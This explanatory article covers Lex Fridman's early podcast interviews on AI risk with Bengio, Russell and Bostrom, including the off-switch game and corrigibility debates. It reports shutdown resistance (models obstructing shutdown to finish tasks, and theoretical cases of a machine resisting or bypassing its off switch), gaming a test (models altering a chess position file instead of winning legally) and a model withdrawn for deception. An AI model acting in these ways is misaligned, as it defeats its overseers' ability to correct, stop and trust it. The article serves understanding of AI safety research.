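# Lex Fridman's early podcast interviews on AI risk with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom, 2018–2020

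## What was the Artificial Intelligence Podcast, and who heard these interviews?

Lex Fridman began the Artificial Intelligence Podcast in 2018, while he was a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It consisted of long interviews, at first mainly with scientists and engineers. He renamed it the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, and it then became one of the most popular interview shows in the world. Three of its first hundred episodes featured prominent thinkers on the future of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks, on which most current AI is based), thought an existential threat from AI very unlikely. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that machines with fixed objectives would escape human control. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, spent most of his interview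 on the idea that we may be living in a computer simulation, and turned to the subject of superintelligent machines only after an hour and a half.

All three interviews came out before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI became an everyday subject.

### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. In 2018, people who saw such a risk in AI were mostly thinking of systems far more capable than those that existed then. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. A superintelligence would have much greater general cognitive ability than humans.

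Alignment means making an AI system's aims match what people want. The control problem is how to keep machines more capable than people from pursuing objectives people do not want. The two overlap, since a perfectly aligned machine would need little control. However, a badly aligned but weak system poses no control problem in this sense, because people can switch it off.

Near-term harms, such as discrimination, surveillance, job loss and autonomous weapons, come from AI that exists now or is expected soon. In everyday speech "AI risk" covers these as well as extinction, so it is hard to tell which kind of harm worried someone who came away from an interview concerned about AI.

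### The host and the show

Fridman grew up in Moscow and moved to the Chicago area with his family when he was about eleven. He received his doctorate from Drexel University in Philadelphia in 2014, with a thesis on identifying people from the way they use computers and phones. He joined MIT the following year and worked there on driver behaviour and semi-autonomous cars. He lists his research interests as human–AI interaction and robotics, a field often called human-centred AI, which deals with how people and automated systems share a task. He was a working researcher when he came to the podcast, but his own subject was not closely related to the long-term questions he asked his guests.

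*The Idiot* (2025), a profile in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that Fridman had earlier filmed a series called *Take It Uneasy*, mostly with people from the judo world, before he turned to scientists and academics in April 2018. Pod Engine's podcast database entry, *Lex Fridman Podcast*, gives a later date for the first episode, 26 August 2018. The most likely explanation is that the conversations went up on YouTube some months before Fridman started an audio feed.

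The podcast covered AI risk from the start. Its first guest was the physicist Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Fridman recalled this when Tegmark returned for episode 155 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Max Tegmark*, and introduced him as outspoken about the long-term existential risks of AI.

In 2018 the show was also partly teaching material. Fridman ran an MIT course on artificial general intelligence, and in the first minute of Lex Fridman Podcast's *Stuart Russell* he introduced the conversation as part of both the course and the podcast. Russell's own research group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, announced it as *Stuart Russell Featured in MIT Interview* (2018), with no mention of the podcast in the heading. MIT's name probably meant more to the group's readers then than Fridman's did.

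Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yoshua Bengio* (2018), episode 4, came out on 20 October 2018 and lasts 43 minutes. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Stuart Russell* (2018), episode 9, followed on 9 December 2018 and lasts 86 minutes. YouTube lists episode 83, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Nick Bostrom*, at just under 117 minutes, dated 25 March 2020. The show's interviews generally grew longer over time, and later ones often ran to two or three hours.

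Fridman's episode descriptions changed too. On the Lex Fridman Podcast site, Bengio's has a few lines on his place beside Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun in the history of deep learning and on his 139,000 citations. The description for *Stuart Russell* contains little beyond a tribute to *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook Russell co-wrote, from which Fridman first learned about AI. By the time of *Nick Bostrom*, the description included sponsors, reading links and a timed outline in seventeen parts.

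That last description still calls the show "the Artificial Intelligence podcast". The new name was in use by 10 October 2020, when *The Lex Fridman podcast* (Broderick, 2020), a piece for a student newspaper in Galway, recommended the show to anyone who liked artificial intelligence, martial arts, philosophy, internet culture and love. The show was therefore renamed between those dates, when it already covered much more than computing. YouTube now shows older episodes under the new name too, so a title such as "Lex Fridman Podcast #9" doesn't tell us what title the first viewers saw.

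### How many people heard them

The Bengio and Russell interviews had a small audience. Fridman rose to prominence in spring 2019 as lead author of an MIT study of drivers using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The study concluded that the drivers stayed attentive, though earlier research on automation had suggested the opposite. Fridman had not put the paper through peer review. Missy Cummings, a Duke University professor who advised the US road-safety regulator, called it "deeply flawed", and it later disappeared from MIT's website. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, praised it and invited Fridman to the company's headquarters.

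The interview they recorded was the show's eighteenth episode, and it was short and highly technical. CJR reported that it raised Fridman's viewership from the thousands into the millions. If that is right, the first listeners to the Bengio and Russell episodes numbered in the thousands, and many were presumably students and people already interested in machine learning. Anyone who joined the larger audience later and heard those two episodes did so by going back to older ones.

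The show was much bigger by the time Bostrom appeared. The best figure from before ChatGPT comes from Fridman's own page for the Lex Fridman Podcast, where a counter last updated on 31 May 2020 shows a total of 35,417,009 listens and views across YouTube and the podcast host Blubrry. Episode 86 had come out on 3 April, so there were at least 86 episodes by the end of May, and the average was at most about 410,000 per episode. Most episodes would have had fewer, since a few famous guests pull the average up. The counter also measures plays rather than people, so someone who started an episode on YouTube and finished it on a phone could easily be counted twice.

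The Bostrom interview has 866,027 views on YouTube. The count is undated, but the channel had 4.82 million subscribers at the time, up from the 3.6 million the Boston Globe reported in February 2024. The count therefore includes at least a year of viewing after ChatGPT's release, and probably more. It is unknown how many of the views came in 2020. The total is modest by the show's later standards. Pod Engine credits Fridman with 860 million YouTube views and 503 episodes, or about 1.7 million views per episode if one ignores his other videos, and the Bostrom interview has around half that.

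The Bostrom episode's view count also doesn't measure how many people watched its discussion of AI risk. The part on superintelligence begins at 1:29:52 and lasts under eighteen minutes. Some viewers will have stopped watching before then, as with any two-hour video. Others saw only that part, because Fridman published it as a separate clip on 30 March 2020. He had released the full interview in the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic, when his viewers had a more immediate danger to think about, and on the same day as a video about an emergency doctor treating Covid patients.

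Subscriber numbers are a rougher measure, but they show how recent much of the audience is. Net Influencer, a trade site, put the YouTube channel at 2.63 million subscribers in about January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. On 1 December 2026 it had 5.08 million, according to CreatorDB's *Lex Fridman*. Nearly half of today's subscribers have therefore joined since ChatGPT's release, and using the present figure for the audience of the 2018 interviews would overstate it many times over. Growth has almost stopped, with 40,000 new subscribers in the past year.

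### Other routes, and the evidence of influence

People curious about dangerous AI in those years had other sources, several of them better known than the podcast. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had been in print since 2014, and Fridman linked to it from the episode page, so the podcast also helped advertise the book.

The comedian Joe Rogan had a far larger podcast, and Musk talked about the future of AI on it in September 2018, six weeks before the Bengio interview. Tubefilter (2018) covered that appearance, a three-hour livestream, mainly because Musk smoked marijuana during it and Tesla's share price fell. Evidently, a large audience for a conversation that touches on AI doesn't guarantee that people will remember the discussion of AI. Bostrom had also been on Rogan's podcast before Fridman's, and Fridman spent about four minutes of his own interview with Bostrom going back over what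 Bostrom and Rogan had said about the simulation argument. Fridman had himself been on Rogan's show four times by October 2020, and Broderick assumed that readers would know him from there.

Sam Harris's podcast has the best evidence of drawing people into communities that work on AI risk. Harris, a philosopher and author, has also discussed AI risk on air. Effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, has sent many people into AI safety. Among members who first heard of the movement through a podcast and named the podcast, 62.6% named his, or at least 144 people. All other shows, including the one run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, shared the remaining 37.4%. But this is little evidence that his discussions of AI drew people in. At least one listener mentioned his episode with the moral philosopher Peter Singer, while apparently none singled out the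 one with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI.

People closer to the technical work tended to value more specialised help. Ninety-nine people, many of them working in alignment or hoping to, rated the resources they had used. Robert Miles's explanatory videos, the AI Safety Camp, an introductory course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, and conversations with researchers did well with everyone. The ratings measure how useful the resources were to people who already knew about the subject, so they do not rule out that some of these people first heard of it on Fridman's show.

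There is no evidence that the interviews with Bengio, Russell and Bostrom changed minds. No before-and-after survey of their listeners exists, nor does any first-person account crediting one of them for a career in AI safety. If such an account turned up but credited only "Lex Fridman", it might refer to a later interview, because he went on to interview Yudkowsky, the AI-safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and OpenAI's Sam Altman, all for a much larger audience.

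The podcast more plausibly influenced a narrower group, the people who build AI. After the Musk interview Fridman gained access to Silicon Valley, and his guests between Russell and Bostrom included Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, and LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. Elizabeth Lopatto wrote in *Jeff Bezos wants Elon Musk to know Blue Origin is serious now* (The Verge, December 2023) that the podcast had a following among the tech elite. A few thousand listeners who build AI could matter more than a million other listeners. But they were also the most likely to have already encountered Russell's and Bostrom's arguments, and a following in 2023 is weak evidence of who was listening in 2018.

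### Fridman as an interviewer

The show also suited a guest like Bezos, Lopatto wrote, because Fridman was "a softball interviewer". Other journalists have made the same complaint at greater length. Julia Black, in Business Insider in April 2023, called the podcast a "safe space for the anti-woke tech elite" and quoted an unnamed AI researcher who thought Fridman might have given up academic rigour for fame. CJR found that he hardly ever challenges falsehoods, and gave examples from his interviews with Donald Trump, Benjamin Netanyahu and Narendra Modi. Siobhan McHugh, a podcast scholar at the University of Wollongong, told the magazine that the result was "glorified PR", though she said listeners could still learn something from it.

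Fridman has never claimed to be a journalist, and his defenders judge him as a teacher. In the Boston Globe in February 2024, Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics at MIT, credited him with "helping people understand science" and placed him at a higher intellectual level than many journalists covering the same subjects. Manolis Kellis, a computational biologist at MIT, said Fridman listens to learn and does not push an agenda. Both men had been guests on the show, Kellis several times, so neither is disinterested. But they know its scientific interviews first-hand, and those resemble the three covered here.

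Most of the criticism concerns interviews with politicians and executives, who have something to sell and facts to avoid. When an academic is explaining a theory, a patient host with a doctorate in engineering may draw out more than a combative one would. But this approach is weaker when experts disagree. Bengio and Russell held sharply different views of existential risk, and Fridman interviewed them seven weeks apart. Because he was disinclined to argue, a listener who heard only one of them could easily have mistaken that guest's opinion for the opinion of the field.

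Fridman's own outlook is hopeful. According to Black, his work centres on the idea that people can be trusted to use technology to become better versions of themselves. Fridman showed similar optimism when he introduced Tegmark in episode 155, moving straight from the existential risks of AI to its "exciting possibilities" and the real-world problems it might solve.

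## What did Stuart Russell say about keeping control of machines?

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Russell explained why he thought the board-game programs that had made the biggest AI headlines by 2018 were harmless, and why he did not expect the same of their successors. He had been writing such programs since his schooldays, when he took a box of punched cards to Imperial College in London every Wednesday and queued to get one chess move out of the computer. An Othello program he later built at Berkeley learned well enough to beat him, which he found exciting.

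### From board games to the real world

A chess program has the rules and the position of every piece, but most of the real world is out of sight, and people plan much further ahead in it than any game requires. Russell's example was a doctorate, which takes about five years and a trillion muscle movements. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, looked 40 to 60 moves ahead. In a 2020 interview, Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, he calculated that fifty commands to a robot's muscles would cover about a tenth of a second.

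Goals are also simpler in games. Go has an agreed definition of winning, but a passenger who asks a self-driving car to go to the airport doesn't want it to ignore everything else to get there, and no one has written down what counts as good driving.

Russell argued that AI advances by removing these simplifications one by one. Algorithms that could handle hidden information, uncertainty and longer plans were already appearing in 2018, and he guessed that each step multiplied the range of things AI could do by a thousand. He thought AlphaGo itself didn't threaten humanity but was a step towards systems that might.

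Russell told the Carnegie Council in February 2020 that a chess program would never think of bribing the referee or hypnotising its opponent, because it was too stupid. Five years later Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had general-purpose language models play a strong chess engine. Some of them, notably OpenAI's o1-preview, altered the file that recorded the position instead of trying to win legally. They could do this because they had access to the computer running the game.

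### The wrong objective

Alan Turing raised the problem of control in a 1951 radio lecture. He thought people might keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, though we would still feel humbled as a species. Russell told Fridman that Turing was wrong about being able to turn off the power, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would not let anyone do so.

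Russell's reason is that engineers normally build AI by making a machine that optimises and then giving it an objective. King Midas did much the same when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. He got exactly that, and died of misery and starvation. After Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned to play better than Samuel, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that we must be certain the purpose we put into the machine is the one we really want. Russell thought this was possible in theory but extremely unlikely in practice, because nobody can list all human concerns in advance.

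Russell argued that a machine that treats its objective as "gospel truth" has no reason to listen to complaints. People could be shouting that it was about to destroy the world, and it would carry on because it was doing the right thing by its own measure. He found the same assumption in statistics, control theory and operations research, and he partly endorsed the idea that corporations already behave like this, with quarterly profit as the objective. The fourth edition of his textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the fixed-objective approach the "standard model" and describes it as probably wrong for the long run.

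Russell argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on, because you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. He was answering AI researchers who had said that a machine would resist being switched off only if someone programmed it to protect itself. His argument assumes a machine that plans ahead to maximise something. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) accepts that assumption for the sake of argument, but points out that nothing in the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, obviously works that way.

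Russell wanted an explanation this specific because engineers can work on the danger if it comes from fixed objectives. The general worry is that we will build machines more intelligent than ourselves and lose control of them. He called this the gorilla problem, because the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to a more intelligent species, ours, and gorillas can now do nothing about their own fate. If this is all we know about the danger, the only remedy is not to build the machines, which he thought very hard to achieve and did not propose.

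### Why an uncertain machine would defer

Russell proposed giving the machine the goal of providing what people want, while leaving it uncertain what that is. If someone says "don't do that", the machine learns that a plan it had judged reasonable was not, and it stops because stopping serves its goal.

The interview contains no mathematics, but Russell and three colleagues had already published some in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper describes a robot with three options. It can act at once, bypassing human oversight; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows the action's value to them, U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U.

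Acting is worth E[U], the average of U. A human who judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring to the human is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than E[U] or 0, and it is greater than both whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring to a human is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the action when it is bad. If the human instead errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4.

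The 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong, which follows from the payoffs. If the robot believes with probability p (at least one half) that the action is good, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e, where e is the human's error rate. The robot therefore defers only if e is less than 1 − p, its own chance of being wrong.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate above which the robot acts alone |
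|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A machine should sometimes act without deferring to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. They also found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is easier to stop but less useful, and that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

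Russell told Fridman that under this approach the interaction with the human becomes part of the problem. His slides from about that time, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), give an example. A person who values paperclips at 49 cents and staples at 51 first chooses between two paperclips, two staples and one of each. A robot then chooses whether to make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Two staples are worth slightly more to the person than one of each, but choosing them would lead the robot to make 90 staples, for a total value of $46.92. If the person takes one of each, this shows that the two are nearly equal in value, so the robot makes 50 of each and the total is $51.00.

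### Does the deference last?

The best-known objection came from Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a machine that defers in order to learn could instead avoid being switched off, study people until it has nothing more to learn, and then do what it has concluded they want. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had conceded something close to this, since in their game the robot can learn only from the human's decision.

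Russell replied in an exchange that the blogger Scott Alexander published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell wrote that a machine that still had something to learn would act cautiously and ask permission, even to keep watching people, unless the watching was certain to do no harm. He argued that it could become sure of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out the true one from the start. If its final estimate of what people want were 0.1% off, he added, they would still get nearly all of it. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He expected any learning rule people now know how to write to end up far from human values.

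Alexander thought the dispute depended on whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of people that nothing would correct. This matters because the confidence in the first column of the table above is the robot's own. Little is lost if a robot defers less because it is justifiably confident, but a mistakenly confident robot ignores people exactly when they are right. Richard Ngo, who designed the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, is harsher. He writes that the machine's uncertainty is a "red herring", because choosing a rule that converges on a good goal is as hard as choosing the goal.

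Other critics have changed the game's assumptions. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that programming errors in the machine's model of what people might value can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Neth considered an assistant that is 90% sure its owner would like a certain hotel, and found that it books without asking once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. People mislead others, and themselves, about what they want more often than that. Neth seems right to conclude that designers must now get the machine's starting beliefs right instead of its objective, which may be no easier.

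*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, contains one of the more awkward results. In its model, the human and the machine each know things the other does not. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files and knows which version of the operating system the code suits, but only the user knows which version is running. Running code on the wrong version does little damage in one case and crashes the computer in the other. If the assistant always asks first, the pair can expect a payoff of 1. If it runs the less dangerous code without asking and checks only before running the other, they can expect 1.75. Even a machine that shares the goals of a perfectly rational user exactly therefore sometimes does best to bypass the off switch, and giving the user more information can even make it defer less. Bypassing the switch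 in these cases benefits the user, but an observer would find it hard to tell such an assistant from one that was out of control.

The off-switch result applies to a machine that is already trying to satisfy human preferences, and building one is a more basic difficulty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls this a difficult open problem in itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that machines normally have settled goals, though it also discusses the rival idea that training which rewards deference could make deference stable. In tests during 2025 and 2026, most language models accepted shutdown most of the time, but some obstructed it to finish a task, occasionally despite explicit instructions to allow it. Developers had not built those models to Russell's design, so the results support his account of the problem more than they test his solution.

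Russell had anticipated part of this. He told Fridman that researchers could prove that one theoretical entity would benefit another, but that the mathematical framework might not match the real world in some crucial way.

### Clicks, drugs and talking machines

Russell thought social media had already shown the harm a fixed objective can do. An algorithm that maximises clicks can do more than match people with things they like. It gets more clicks from people who are easier to predict, so its best strategy is to change people by pushing them towards the nearest extreme. He thought there was a reasonable argument that this was helping to destroy democracy.

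However, an algorithm gains from changing the user only if it chooses items to get later clicks as well as the next one. In 2022, Russell, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell demonstrated the effect with simulated users.

Experiments on real users only partly support Russell. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election and found no significant change in polarisation. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reduced hostile political posts in people's feeds on X for ten days, and those people's feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale. In an experiment by Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026), seven weeks of X's ranked feed moved users towards conservative positions on some issues but did not make them more hostile to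 the other side. Feeds can evidently change opinions somewhat, but none of these experiments tested Russell's central claim, that feeds make people more predictable.

Russell's remedy was to regulate software the way the United States regulates drugs. A surgeon with a bad idea finds out after three or four patients die, he said, but a drug company may sell billions of pills before anyone notices the heart attacks, so the Food and Drug Administration requires staged trials. Software spreads just as widely, but nobody checked what "undergrads with too much caffeine" released to the human race. Fridman suggested that customers would abandon a product that corrupted society. Russell replied that the product might first break the political system on which capitalism depends.

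The European Union's Digital Services Act now comes closest to his proposal. It requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their recommendation systems every year and pay for independent audits. Unlike drug law, it does not require proof of safety before release.

Russell had more success with his simplest demand, that a machine should always identify itself as one. He mentioned a new Californian law, which he described as covering only fraudulent transactions and attempts to influence votes. It also covers bots that deceive people to sell them something, even without fraud. Since January 2026 California has also required companion chatbots to disclose that they are artificial if a reasonable person might be fooled. The EU's AI Act has applied a broader rule since August 2026, requiring that people be told they are dealing with an AI system unless it is obvious, with an exception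 for some police work.

### Rutherford's moonshine

Fridman asked why most AI researchers were not worried. Russell blamed motivated cognition, or believing what one would like to be true, and compared AI researchers to the physicists of the 1930s. In a speech on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as moonshine. Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By the time governments took the idea seriously, they were in an arms race, and Russell thought this was why there had been no early oversight of nuclear weapons.

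Russell had collected some of his colleagues' excuses for dismissing the risk from AI. One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Another compared dangerous AI to a black hole appearing next to the Earth, and Russell replied that physicists were not all working to make one. He also complained that Stanford's hundred-year study of AI had called superhuman AI probably impossible. The study's 2016 report had said this about a "race of superhuman robots", which is slightly easier to dismiss than superhuman AI in general.

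The Rutherford story shows that a great expert can turn out to be wrong about his own field overnight, but it can't show that today's sceptics are wrong, since experts have also dismissed many things that never happened. A charge of wishful thinking is easy to make against the people who worry about AI, too. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Russell's university, called superintelligence a science-fiction term in an interview for the French newspaper Libération (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He said that young people who resign from AI companies over the danger get to feel virtuous and important. Bengio is a better test of Russell's diagnosis, because he thought an existential threat very unlikely in 2018 and later changed his mind.

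### Misuse and dependence

Russell said that solving the control problem would not stop people from misusing AI. Someone like Dr Evil would have no interest in using the safe version, and might build an unsafe system that escaped his control as well. Russell saw this as a problem partly for the police and partly for the profession, which would have to teach its members what kinds of AI are safe.

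Russell seemed more troubled by overuse, which he named after the film *WALL-E*, in which machines look after obese, idle passengers on a spaceship. Civilisation has always passed from one human mind to the next. He estimated that more than 100 billion people have each spent about ten years learning how to keep it going, or a trillion person-years. If machines take over the knowledge, people lose the incentive to learn it, and the loss would be hard to reverse. He recommended E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, about a society that collapses in this way.

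Russell said a well-designed machine would recognise that people want autonomy and would refuse to fly them to the top of Everest. But he expected people to overrule it, because we are short-sighted and lazy. This is in tension with the rest of his programme, since people can overrule a machine that defers to them.

### How soon, and what he thinks now

Russell said that researchers' median estimate for superhuman AI was 40 to 50 years away, and that people in Asia expected it sooner. A 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues had found similar estimates, with respondents overall giving an even chance within 45 years and Asian respondents giving an even chance within 30. Russell thought it would probably take longer, which implies some time after 2060. He added that about half a dozen breakthroughs were still missing, and that any of them could come as suddenly as Leo Szilard's idea for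 a nuclear chain reaction.

His estimate now looks too slow. In 2020 he told the Carnegie Council that AI would figure out language in the coming decade, and ChatGPT appeared less than three years later. When Grace's team repeated their survey in 2023, the median estimate of the researchers surveyed had moved to 2047.

Russell has also changed his mind about stopping AI development. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. In June 2026 he warned that humanity was losing control of the technology, according to the German wire report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026). He had once hoped for provably beneficial machines, but by October he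 was saying in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* that the task might have no solution. OpenAI had just scrapped a model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive, and Russell said, "I think it's about time."

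## What did Yoshua Bengio say about existential risk in 2018, and why did he change his mind?

Bengio spent most of his Lex Fridman Podcast interview explaining what neural networks could not yet do. Roughly halfway through, he and Fridman discussed existential risk for about three minutes. Bengio called it very unlikely, mainly because he had a low opinion of the networks of 2018.

### What the networks lacked

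Bengio thought networks trained on large collections of images or text understood their data only at a basic level. Even in grid worlds, toy environments his group had built, the best methods needed millions of examples where a person might need dozens.

When Fridman asked whether larger networks would help, Bengio said it was clear to him that going from 100 layers to 10,000 would not solve the problem. He agreed that a network with an adult's broad knowledge of the world would need more computing power than was then available, but he thought the way networks learned mattered more. He wanted networks to look for causes and to learn by acting on the world, as infants do when they seek out whatever surprises them, instead of passively observing data.

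Knowledge of causes helps when circumstances change. Machine learning usually assumes that the data a system handles in use will be like its training data. But people can follow a science-fiction novel set on another planet because the laws of physics still apply there, even if everything looks strange. Bengio hoped to build networks that kept such rules separate, as old rule-based AI programs had. A network could then revise one rule without damaging the rest, whereas the networks of 2018 often lost old knowledge when they learned something new.

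Bengio expected conversation to be hard for machines for the same reason. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases to tell what "it" means. He thought such non-linguistic knowledge was the hardest part of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

ChatGPT came out four years later. Bengio told ACM ByteCast (2024), a computing society's podcast, that he had expected machines to take at least ten years, and perhaps several decades, to master language. Researchers already knew that larger models trained on more data got steadily better at predicting the next word. Bengio had not foreseen that this improvement would amount to mastering language, and he now considered scale the most important cause of that mastery.

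His emphasis on how networks learn has held up better. The reasoning models of 2024 owed much to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. He had told Fridman that it would matter greatly in the long run, even though Google was not making money from AlphaGo. Yet in a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said these models had broken through barriers he had expected to last many more years.

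### A meteorite strike

Bengio told Fridman that the idea of an AI "getting loose" went against his understanding of current machine learning. He compared existential risk from AI to the risk of a meteorite destroying the Earth. He called AI risk worth studying academically but not a pressing question, and added that nobody knew what AI would be like in 50 years.

This was a reasonable view of the machines of 2018, but Russell was worried about later ones. He also thought superhuman AI was decades away, so he and Bengio disagreed less about when the danger might come than about whether to prepare for it now. When a colleague compared dangerous AI to a black hole, Russell replied that people are trying to build AI, and the same reply applies to the meteorite comparison.

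Bengio later abandoned the view that existential risk was not pressing because it was unlikely. In his 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he argued that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves attention when so much is at stake. A year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he cited a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%, which he thought was far too high to dismiss as a remote possibility.

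### What should the public worry about?

Fridman asked how people should talk about AI safety when many of them got their ideas from the film *Ex Machina*. Bengio replied that stories of Terminators and all-destroying superintelligence were not very useful to the public. He said the public should be debating face recognition, autonomous weapons, job losses, discrimination and the concentration of power, some of which could threaten democracy. Bostrom also wanted to keep near-term and long-term questions separate.

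After ChatGPT, many critics went further and argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 Nature editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". By then Bengio was also warning about extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about existential risk, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that they all had the same tone. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would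 matter.

| Effect of reading about existential risk | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5 scale) | +0.28 | not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 (n.s.) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10 scale) | not measured | −0.42 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
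| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10 scale) | not measured | +0.36 (n.s.) | +0.07 (n.s.) |

*n.s. = not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.*

The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in May, which was not quite statistically significant and did not recur in the larger June experiment. People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

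This is good evidence about how individuals react just after reading a few headlines. But a parliament or a research funder has limited time and money to divide between the two kinds of harm, whereas someone filling in a survey can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, therefore treats the effect on institutions as an open question.

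Critics say that talk of extinction inflates investment in AI, gives technology executives too much influence over policy and lets companies steer debate towards the future. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes each of these claims. It argues, for example, that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that companies already worry about immediate harms because these damage their brands. But it accepts that executives who lobby for self-regulation could distract from present problems.

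In 2024, Bengio responded to people who had asked him to stop discussing catastrophe because it would "suck all the air out of the room". He said that nobody tells climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of exploited child workers, and that both groups of AI critics want governments to regulate.

His 2018 advice is better supported as a way to get people to care about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

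### Bias and moral values

Bengio wanted governments to start regulating some uses of AI immediately. Almost any record of human decisions contains bias, so a program that learns from it will tend to discriminate too. Researchers already had methods of making predictions less sensitive to characteristics such as race or sex. In one of these, adversarial training, a second network is trained to detect the characteristic from the first network's internal workings, while the first is trained to make it undetectable. He thought such methods were mature enough for governments to require insurers, for example, to use them. Companies would not use them voluntarily, because their predictions might become less accurate.

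He also hoped to give computers moral values, though he didn't expect to do so within five or ten years. He would start by teaching them to recognise situations that make people angry, especially unfair ones, perhaps among video game characters. But a machine could learn to predict anger without caring about avoiding injustice, and the same skill would also be useful for manipulating people.

In 2024 Bengio described bias as an early case of misalignment. Designers do not want a racist system, but they do not know how to make it learn exactly what they intend. He compared the problem to training a cat to stay off the kitchen table and having it learn to stay off only while its owner is watching.

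### Can a company keep a breakthrough secret?

Bengio disliked the picture of science in *Ex Machina*, in which a reclusive billionaire builds a thinking robot at his remote estate. He said that research advances in small steps through a large community, and that even a team working in isolation would fail. He added that experts more or less know what is happening in their field, including inside companies, because information leaks. Fridman asked whether a company could make a set of breakthroughs that other researchers never discovered. Bengio thought it possible but unlikely.

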